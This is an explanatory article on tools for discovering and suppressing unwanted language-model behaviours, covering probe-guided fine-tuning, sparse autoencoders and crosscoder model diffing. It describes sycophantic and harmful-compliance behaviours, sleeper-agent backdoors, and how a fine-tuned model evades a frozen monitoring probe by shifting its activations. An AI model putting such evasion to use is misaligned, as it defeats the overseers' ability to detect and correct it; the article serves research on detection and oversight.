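# Finding unwanted behaviours to suppress in language models when nobody has specified them in advance

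## The problem: suppressing a behaviour that nobody has labelled

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more selective material, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Fine-tuning can also leave the model with behaviours its developers never intended. If they can describe such a behaviour and collect examples of it, they have several ways to train it out. A recent method, probe-guided fine-tuning, trains the model using the output of a detector that looks for the behaviour in the model's internal computation. But building the detector requires examples, and developers can only collect examples of a behaviour they know about.

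According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began putting more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors in 2025, starting with GPT-5.1. The habit went unnoticed at first because it caused no sharp change in evaluation scores or training metrics. OpenAI checked for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and it included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had run into a few. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but this caused little alarm. Months later, with GPT-5.4, staff found that the optional "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers with creature words, and the habit had spread to conversations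 without the setting. GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause.

The goblins did little harm, and a text search was enough to find them in the training data, but only once somebody knew which word to search for.

A more serious case was the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The offline evaluations had looked good, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and could have written examples of it, but they lacked a reason to look for it in this update.

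### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises this list, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main channel for these numbers, the residual stream, as a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

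An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Many properties of a text, or of the model's behaviour, seem to correspond to directions, with the property growing stronger the farther an activation extends along its direction. In a toy model with two-number activations, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, might represent flattery. A token with activation (2, 1) then has a projection onto v of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A token with activation (1, −2) has a projection of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so it counts as less flattering. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that models encode in curved or otherwise non-linear ways.

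A linear probe is a direction with a threshold. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, collect the activations, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for an activation h that has the property and negative for one that lacks it. With w = v and b = −0.5, the two tokens above score 1.5 and −1.5. A simpler method computes the direction by subtracting the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it. Both methods need labelled examples. A probe that classifies well shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it when producing an answer.

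Steering is a way to check for such use. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtract one, while the model generates text, and watch whether the behaviour changes. Subtracting 2.0 × v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero, so the flattery component is gone and the rest of the activation is unchanged. In practice, an intervention along one direction can disturb several properties at once, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

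A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds directions without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once. In the toy model, it might rewrite (2, 1) as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6). Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has one direction and a strength for each token. The latents have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which a latent is strongest and work out what it stands for.

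Steering works only while somebody keeps intervening, whereas fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes its activations. Updating every weight takes a lot of compute, so many experiments train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) keeps an original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, whereas B and A at rank two have 49,152 in total. Ranks as low as one or two were sufficient for GPT-3 in the paper's experiments. Subtracting BA restores the original matrix exactly, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

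### Where labels enter probe-guided fine-tuning

Developers first fit a probe on activations from completions labelled for the unwanted behaviour. The harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) use 750 harmful and 750 benign completions. The model then writes its own answers, the probe scores their activations, and each training step adjusts a LoRA adapter to lower the score, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour on ordinary requests. Developers still need the labels throughout training, because the version of the method that works keeps refitting the probe on the same labelled examples as the model changes.

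Choosing the training prompts also requires some knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. In the harmfulness experiments, the prompts came from separate sets of harmful and benign instructions. A developer who does not know what the behaviour is will not know which prompts bring it out.

### A direction, a description or an alarm

Tools that look for unknown behaviours produce different kinds of output, some much closer to a training signal than others.

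Some methods return a direction. A crosscoder, for instance, is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, in which each latent has a separate direction for each model. A latent that matters to only one model may represent something the other lacks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders for uncovering "unknown unknowns", as a first step to be followed by rigorous validation. A direction suits probe-guided training because projecting activations onto it gives a score for every token. But it comes without a description of what it represents, which may be an unwanted behaviour, a harmless one, or nothing new. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of a feature the model already had, and that dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. Before training against the direction, someone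 has to read the texts on which it is strong, guess the behaviour, and steer along the direction to see whether that behaviour appears and disappears.

Others return a description in words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens and returns a list of tokens. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. The tools in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) return sentences about how one model's answers differ from another's. These sentences can be accurate but miss an important difference. One of the test models, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma, answered as if its user were a woman. Both methods in the comparison correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption about the user.

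When a description of the unwanted behaviour is right, developers can write prompts to match it, label the model's answers and fit an ordinary probe. This reduces the problem to the labelled case, but it requires a new dataset. The probe will detect whatever the description covers, which may be narrower or broader than the behaviour.

An alarm is a score on one particular input that doesn't show what is wrong. The nearest well-known example is a detector for "sleeper agents", models whose developers trained them to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, sets off a harmful policy. As Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues built the detector in 2024 from labelled pairs of texts in which a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered yes in one and no in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour,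 yet the detector reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The detector computes its score by projecting the model's activations onto a direction, which is not necessarily a good target for training. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the result by the distance between the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs, which was large enough for many directions to separate them. Separating the two groups therefore does not show that this particular direction produces the behaviour.

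An alarm gives developers a set of flagged inputs. They still have to read the inputs, discard the false alarms, work out what the rest have in common, and assemble a labelled set. An alarm therefore leaves more work to do before suppression than a description does, though it can be immediately useful for other purposes, such as holding back an answer for review.

### How unsupervised the tools are

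In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared two checkpoints of AllenAI's open model OLMo 2, from before and after a round of preference training on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For a random sample of real user prompts, they took the difference in activations between the later checkpoint's answer and the earlier one's. For a random sample of training pairs, they took the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected answer. They then clustered the prompts and pairs by how closely these differences aligned, without specifying any behaviour to look for.

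One cluster showed the model learning to put titles in bold, and another showed it answering "Hi" at greater length. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions attached, which the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. The matching training pairs wrongly marked the compliant answer as preferred. The clustering does not rank this cluster above the one with bold titles. Xiao and Aranguri picked it out, partly because compliance with harmful requests matters for safety, unlike formatting.

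They made examples of the behaviour only after that choice. They generated 150 prompts that combined a harmful request with an innocuous instruction such as "no more than 50 words", averaged the resulting activation differences into one vector, and used it to rank the training pairs. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and switching the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%. A language model judged which answers were harmful. This method starts with an unsupervised candidate and ends with a suppressed behaviour, but it works by changing the training data, not by training against a probe.

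Some supervision also comes before any candidate behaviours are found. Xiao and Aranguri had to choose a checkpoint to compare with and a pool of prompts, and the preference pairs were labelled, though not for this behaviour. The choice of comparison matters too in *Hodoscope* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents. It searches for actions that are overrepresented in one group of runs relative to others, rather than actions that are rare overall, on the reasoning that misbehaviour tends to occur unevenly across models and benchmarks. A human reviewer then decides which of the distinctive patterns are problematic. A habit common to all the groups would not stand out, so the choice of groups limits what the search can find.

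Developers can delegate the final judgement to a language model, and may have little choice when there are thousands of candidates. The judge's instructions then have to specify what counts as unwanted. The goblins would have been a hard case for such a judge. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The habit was unwanted because of its frequency, so a judge that sees one answer at a time would have little reason to object.

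These tools are also hard to test, because when a behaviour is truly unknown, nobody can say what a tool has missed. Researchers therefore often use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw. Xiao and Aranguri repeat an objection by Minder and colleagues that such narrow training leaves unusually strong traces in the activations, which makes the flaw too easy to find. They offer the OLMo 2 behaviour as an "in-the-wild" alternative, because it arose from an ordinary training pipeline.

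Evidence on whether unsupervised tools can replace labels comes from several kinds of study. Some are training experiments with probes. Others compare models, either released ones whose true differences nobody knows or ones in which researchers planted the change. Causal tests have mostly examined emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In blind audits, investigators search for a behaviour that somebody else has hidden in a model. In anomaly detection, researchers try to flag unusual activations without any examples of the fault.

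## What probe-guided training needs from a direction

Early uses of probes in training combined them with another signal. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, and penalised those markers. Optimising against the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probe is the only part of the objective that concerns the unwanted behaviour, so the paper's results show fairly directly what a direction has to do in this kind of training and what else the training needs.

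The researchers needed models that misbehave. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct modified by "abliteration", which removes the directions behind a model's refusals. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B unmodified.

### The training objective

The researchers first fit the probe. They run the 750 harmful and 750 benign completions through the model and record every token's activation h at layer 19. They give each token the label of its completion, so even the word "the" in a harmful answer counts as harmful. They then fit w and b so that the score z = w·h + b is above 1 for harmful tokens and below −1 for benign ones, as far as possible.

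Each training step starts with eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The current model answers them in up to 256 tokens each (this is what "on-policy" means: the model trains on its own present answers), and the probe scores every token. The loss on these scores is

L_probe = the average over all tokens of max(0, 1 + z).

A token with z = 2 has a penalty of 3, a token with z = 0 has a penalty of 1, and a token with z at or below −1 has no penalty. The optimiser calculates how each weight in the LoRA adapter affects the scores, then changes the weights to lower those scores. The penalty term does not specify what a good answer would look like.

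The full objective adds an anchor to the original model:

L = L_probe + β × L_KL.

L_KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The researchers compute it on 16 ordinary exchanges per step and weight it by β, which is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

The regimes differ in how they treat the probe after a training step changes the model. In the frozen regime, the probe stays the same. In the updated regime, the researchers run the same labelled completions through the changed model and continue fitting the probe on the new activations for 2,000 small steps before the next training step. In a variant of this regime, they fit a new probe from scratch each time. The harmfulness runs last 50 training steps. The honesty runs last 30 and supervise 16 layers at once, using labelled examples and prompts from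 a dataset in which models had instructions to deceive.

The researchers also tried groups of probes, an idea they adapted from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). One linear probe divides the activation space in two. Several probes at the same layer enclose a region, called a polytope, where no probe gives a positive score. A token outside this region counts as harmful. For example, if two probes have w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), both with b = 0, the activation (2, −3) scores 2 on the first and −3 on the second. It therefore lies outside the region, and its loss is 3 + 0 = 3. During fitting, every probe has to give benign tokens a negative score, but each harmful token is assigned to a single probe, which has to give it a positive score. This lets the probes specialise. Chen and colleagues found that their probes came to detect different kinds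 of unsafe content, although the training data was labelled only "safe" or "unsafe".

The main version uses 16 probes and first passes the activation through a small learned layer, which allows curved boundaries. The number of probes seems to matter less than whether they are updated as the model changes. On Mistral, polytopes with 1 to 64 probes gave largely overlapping trade-offs between harmfulness and usefulness. Returning only one direction therefore does not put an unsupervised tool at a great disadvantage.

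### How a model evades a frozen probe

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so z is the first number. A harmful answer with activation (2, 1) has z = 2 and a loss of 3. A benign answer with activation (−2, 1) has z = −2 and a loss of zero. The adapter can learn to add (−3, 0) to every activation, whatever the text. This moves the harmful answer to (−1, 1), where its loss is zero, and the benign answer to (−5, 1). The gap between them is still 4, so the information that distinguishes them is intact, and the model can keep giving harmful answers.

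Much the same happened in the real models. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. This score measures, from 0 to 1, how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. The frozen linear probe's average score fell for both harmful and benign completions, until the harmful average was on the benign side of the boundary. The two groups remained separable, and a new linear probe fitted to the Mistral model after this training reached an AUROC of 0.88, the same as before. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes the same shift across a fixed boundary, but its models and training regimes are so similar to these that it should probably not count as an independent replication.

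Refitting the probe removes the gain from such a shift. In the example, the labelled harmful text now sits at (−1, 1) and the benign one at (−5, 1). A probe with w = (0.5, 0) and b = 1.5 gives them scores of 1 and −1, so the loss for a harmful answer is 2 again. A second shift would help only until the next refit. The loss stays low if the model instead writes an answer whose activations lie near those of the benign texts. It could also stay low if the model came to represent harmful and benign texts identically, so that no probe could separate them. However, probes fitted after training still separated them well.

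The example leaves out that the updated linear probes in the real runs changed direction as well as offset. By the end of training, some had turned about 90 degrees from their initial direction, so a direction that was correct at the start can be almost perpendicular to the one that later steps use.

Some of this ageing occurs even when nobody trains against the probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for coding. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A direction that a tool finds today may therefore be a poorer detector after ordinary training.

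### Results with updated probes

The clearest comparison in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses 40 harmful requests that were not used for training or checkpoint selection. The figures are StrongREJECT scores, so lower is safer.

| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
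| Mistral, 16-probe polytope | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16-probe polytope | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The differences between one probe and sixteen are uneven, and with 40 requests the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference between frozen and updated probes appears in every row.

Many answers also got low scores by being useless. In the selected models with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses to harmful requests. Often the model changed the subject to something harmless, or produced something that looked like the requested item but lacked the parts needed to make it work. A large share of the output, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text. When asked for a strategy for posting fabricated customer reviews, the Llama model introduced a strategy and then counted upwards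 from 1. The objective penalises activations on the wrong side of the boundary, so disrupted text can satisfy it as well as a polite refusal can.

General benchmarks showed little of this, because the selected models kept at least 95% of their original performance on ordinary tasks. To detect it, somebody had to give the model harmful requests and read its answers.

The honesty results look better in this respect. The researchers used MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to plain questions. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, to 0.70 with the 16-probe polytope, and to 0.75 with a polytope that omits the extra learned layer. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when asked to argue that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the trained model replied that it had. The size of the gain is less certain, because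 the test used only 100 prompts and the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on those same prompts, which tends to inflate the reported score.

New linear probes fitted after training separated held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Developers can therefore still monitor these models if they refit the probes. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether anyone should train on model internals.

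Further fine-tuning can undo the suppression. When the researchers fine-tuned the polytope-trained Llama model on 400 harmless conversations, its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, given the same conversations, moved only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small adapter and restores the underlying model's behaviour. Developers who used the method on a newly found behaviour would need a detector or a set of prompts to check for it again after every later round of fine-tuning.

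### Frozen probes that only judge text

A frozen probe can be useful in some kinds of training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used one in two ways to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They asked the model to respond to toxic online comments and fitted each probe on 500 of its responses, labelled by an existing toxicity classifier.

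In the first method, the original model writes five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The probe ranks the responses to each comment by toxicity. The least toxic becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the most toxic becomes the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. Using the toxicity classifier to choose the pairs instead lowered it to 11%. After training, the probe used for ranking still had an AUROC of 0.977, so it could still detect toxicity.

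The second method, which is closer to the probe-guided objective, adds the probe's estimate of toxicity to the ordinary loss as a penalty while the model learns to imitate toxic comments. This training raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it. Each rate comes from 100 responses, so the penalty made a difference of three responses. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. The nine-point drop under preference training is more persuasive, but it is still a difference of nine responses.

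Wehner and Fritz suggest that the ranking probe remained accurate because preference training encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. A simpler possibility is that training puts no pressure on the model to evade the probe. The probe scores only the original model's responses, before training begins, and the optimiser never backpropagates through that score, so shifting the activations would not improve the training objective. Wehner and Fritz's hypothesis also has to explain why probes remained more accurate after probe-based training than after classifier-based training, even though the model saw only pairs of texts in both cases. The experiment used only one seed, so chance is also a possible explanation.

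Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used another method to keep the model from learning to evade the probe. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement learning to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes that supplied the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could change its text but not how the copy represented it. Prasad and colleagues report that this prevented evasion in their runs, but that stronger optimisation might still produce it, for instance through text that misleads the copy.

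They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on a system that runs alongside the model, uses detectors to flag doubtful claims, and inserts the best of 32 attempted corrections into the answer. Without that system, the model's answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations. Those answers made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so the reduction did not come simply from saying less.

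Both methods successfully use a frozen probe to evaluate text by preventing the trained model's activations from affecting the evaluation. But labels had already established what each probe detected. The labels for Prasad and colleagues' probe came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the claims with web searches.

### What a discovered direction still lacks

None of these experiments trained against a direction from an unsupervised tool, so what follows is an inference from them. Refitting a probe requires labelled completions, which a direction alone does not provide. If the probe's score acts directly on the model's activations, a direction alone therefore supports only a frozen probe, which the models evaded. Ranking answers in advance, or having the probe read a frozen copy of the model, would avoid that failure, but somebody would still need evidence that a high score means the unwanted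 behaviour. The tool must therefore lead to labelled examples as well as a direction.

Developers can partly work around this. If the activations only shift, as in the example, developers could recentre them on ordinary text after every step, which takes no labels. The rotation of the updated probes suggests that this would not be enough for long. Developers could also use the direction to select examples, by scoring a large body of text with the original model and treating the highest and lowest scorers as provisional positives and negatives. They could then refit the direction, but this would repeat any mistake it contains. For example, if the direction tracks the topic of weapons rather than willingness to help build them, the selected texts would be about weapons, and each refitted direction would track the topic again. A person or a judge model therefore still has to read the texts.

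Before developers use a candidate direction in this kind of training, they need five things:

- They need its sign, meaning which way along the direction the unwanted behaviour lies. With w = (−1, 0) in the earlier example, the harmful answer at (2, 1) scores −2 and costs nothing, while the benign answer at (−2, 1) scores 2 and costs 3, so training would push the model the wrong way. A comparison of two checkpoints does not settle the matter, since the later model may have lost a good habit and not gained a bad one.

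- The loss needs a threshold and a scale, which fix the point at which a token stops costing anything. If b were −5 in the same example, with w = (1, 0), the harmful answer would score −3 and escape. If b were 5, the benign answer would score 3 and cost 4. Wehner and Fritz set their thresholds on 50 held-out labelled responses. Ranking candidate answers, as they did for preference training, requires the sign but no threshold.

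- The direction has to be specific to the behaviour. This is hard to judge even with labels. Ten probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted for the same purpose on different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so quite different directions can pass the same test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes for truthfulness both scored 1.000 on validation data, but 0.080 and 0.986 on a further set of trials; the lower score is far worse than guessing. A qualitative analysis in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that a lie detector depended mostly on whether a response was false but also, to some extent, on spurious cues. And in one of the probe-trained Llama model's answers, which turned a request about bombs into a dessert recipe, a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave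 its highest scores to the word "bomb". Training against an unspecific direction would suppress harmless things along with the behaviour, or in place of it.

- There has to be evidence that the direction plays a causal role, which accurate classification alone does not provide. Labels at least tie a fitted probe to the behaviour, whether or not anyone steers with it. A candidate direction has no such tie until a steering test supplies one.

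- Finally, there have to be labelled texts for refitting, some with the behaviour and some without, and prompts that bring it out in the model's own answers. The texts should include cases in which the behaviour and its usual accompaniments come apart, or refitting may settle on the accompaniments. The amount need not be enormous. In a comparison on Mistral, probe-guided training gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs of completions, and about the same balance with 5,000. Small budgets are the likely situation for a behaviour that has only just come to light, though 500 pairs is still far more than the few examples a search might turn up, and whether a probe can manage with so few is a separate question.

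## Comparing released models, where the true differences are unknown

Researchers can find candidate directions without labels by comparing the activations of two existing models, such as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model its developers made from it. This can reveal unexpected differences, but researchers have to judge each apparent difference indirectly. Much of this work uses crosscoders, and a good part of it has gone into distinguishing differences between the models from side effects of the crosscoder's own training.

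### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they call a preliminary note. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for every token. An encoder turns each pair into one list of latent strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Two decoders then rebuild both activations from this one list. Latent i has a direction aᵢ in model A and a direction bᵢ in model B, so, leaving out a constant offset for each model,

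ĥ_A = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … and ĥ_B = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The strengths are common to both models, so an active latent contributes to both reconstructions unless one of its two directions has length zero.

In a 2025 follow-up, also from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss as

L = the average over tokens of ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

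The squared terms measure the reconstruction errors. The sum after λ, called an L1 penalty, adds a term for each active latent in proportion to its strength and to the lengths of its two directions. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction errors.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which encourages latents to become exclusive to one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The penalty is then 1.1, of which the short direction adds 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions stacked into one vector, it would be √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and the short direction would add only 0.005. With separate lengths, training shrinks the short direction to zero unless it improves the reconstruction of model B enough to offset the penalty it adds.

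After training, researchers sort the latents by their relative decoder norm, ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖). A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent about equally, while a value near 1 means that it is exclusive to A and a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B. The latent above has a value of 1 / 1.1 = 0.91. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues would not call it exclusive, because they require a value above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This gives ½ × (0.9 / 1 + 1) = 0.95, which is above their cut-off of 0.9, so they would call the same latent exclusive.

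Models can also differ in the latents they share. For most shared latents, the two models' directions are nearly parallel, but for some they are unrelated or even opposite. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret the latents in this second group as concepts that both models have but use differently. Many of these latents respond to a single token in a specific context.

### Exclusive latents that come in matching sets

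Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, both resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text. The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. Among those the researchers could interpret, the base model's resembled the fine-tuned model's, and both sets included latents for chatbot behaviour. A latent "exclusive" to the fine-tuned model is poor evidence that fine-tuning added anything if a similar latent is "exclusive" to the base model.

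To investigate the first property, the researchers made synthetic activations from a known list of concepts. Exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones when 4,096 latents were available for 450 concepts, but they were active more often when 1,024 were available for 700. The researchers propose that a shortage of dictionary entries explains this. Training penalises a shared latent twice as much as an exclusive one, but a shared latent also reduces the error in both models, so its net gain is twice as large whenever a latent is worth having. An exclusive latent gets an entry only if it accounts for a lot of activity in its one model, which it can do by responding to several unrelated things. The shortage is severe in real models, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far too small to hold everything the model represents.

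Such mixed latents would be too vague to train against. The researchers reduced the mixing by setting aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, forcing each of these to have the same direction in both models, and applying only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared latents absorbed much of the activity common to both models. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a single recognisable meaning, usually connected with tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a second comparison, with a sleeper agent whose trigger and harmful response were known, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or the response.

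Taking chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data removed about 20% of the exclusive latents, but the two models still had similar numbers of them. The synthetic models did not show this balance, and neither did an open replication by Kissane and colleagues, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect it comes from something particular to their models or training set-up. They reproduced it by changing the synthetic data so that some concepts were often active in one model but not the other on the same token. The real models might both have a concept of refusing a request but apply it in slightly different situations, and the crosscoder would then represent it with two exclusive latents, one for each model. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the balance.

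### How the penalty makes shared concepts look new

Minder and colleagues tested such latents more directly. They trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. It produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Many were hard to interpret, and the researchers identified two ways the penalty could have created them from concepts the base model also has.

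They call one of these "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept lies along one direction, with size 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent has strength 1 whenever the concept is present. If a model's decoder direction has length a and the concept's true size in that model is c, the loss for that model is (c − a)² + λa. This is lowest at a = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction gets a length of zero. Judged by relative norm, the latent now looks fully exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has the concept at 30% of the size.

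The other is "latent decoupling". A single shared latent with strength f and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. The crosscoder can get the same reconstruction from one latent that exists only in the base model and another that exists only in the chat model, each with strength f. Their penalties also add up to 2f, so the loss is the same and training does not favour the shared latent.

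Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling to find the affected latents. For each apparently exclusive latent, they take its strengths and its chat direction and calculate the multiple, β, that best fits a given part of each model's activations. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's.

To check for shrinkage, they fit what remains of each activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. In the example, β is 0.3 / 0.7 for the base model and 1 / 0.7 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. For a concept absent from the base model, the ratio would be about zero. To check for decoupling, they fit the crosscoder's reconstructions instead, where a high ratio means that other latents already supply the concept to the base model's reconstruction.

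Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its ratio is below 0.2 in the shrinkage check and below 0.5 in the decoupling check. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Their shrinkage ratios went up to about 0.5, and many of their decoupling ratios were as high as those of ordinary shared latents. The researchers also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, much as in the synthetic experiment with refusals. But the pairs involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, so near-perfect duplicates are only a small part of the problem.

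The researchers addressed this by changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the n × k largest contributions and sets the rest to zero, with k = 100 in this experiment. It has no penalty on length, so training is no longer under pressure to shrink a direction that helps with reconstruction. Splitting a shared concept in two is also discouraged, because it uses two of the limited places where one would do. This crosscoder had fewer apparently exclusive latents, but most of them passed both checks. To compare equal numbers, the researchers took its 3,176 most chat-leaning latents, and more of these passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold. They found the same pattern in two Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

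Next, they tested whether the latents affect the chat model's output. They added the contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. When they ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each answer, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that the norm ranked lower did slightly better, so the norm did not identify the latents that mattered most. When they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half was nearly as effective as the top BatchTopK half.

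Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One was active when a user asked for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not when a user said they disliked French people, and another had the opposite pattern. A third responded to false statements by the user, and a fourth responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" When the researchers steered the chat model with refusal latents, it refused to explain how to make cheese. About 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which suggests that much of what makes a chat model different happens there.

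This is good evidence for the individual latents, but Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that is now active in different places. Barez and colleagues add that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK, and recommend treating every exclusive latent as a hypothesis. The distinction may not matter much for suppressing a behaviour, since an old concept used in a new way can be just as harmful. It matters more to a developer who wants to know which training stage caused the behaviour.

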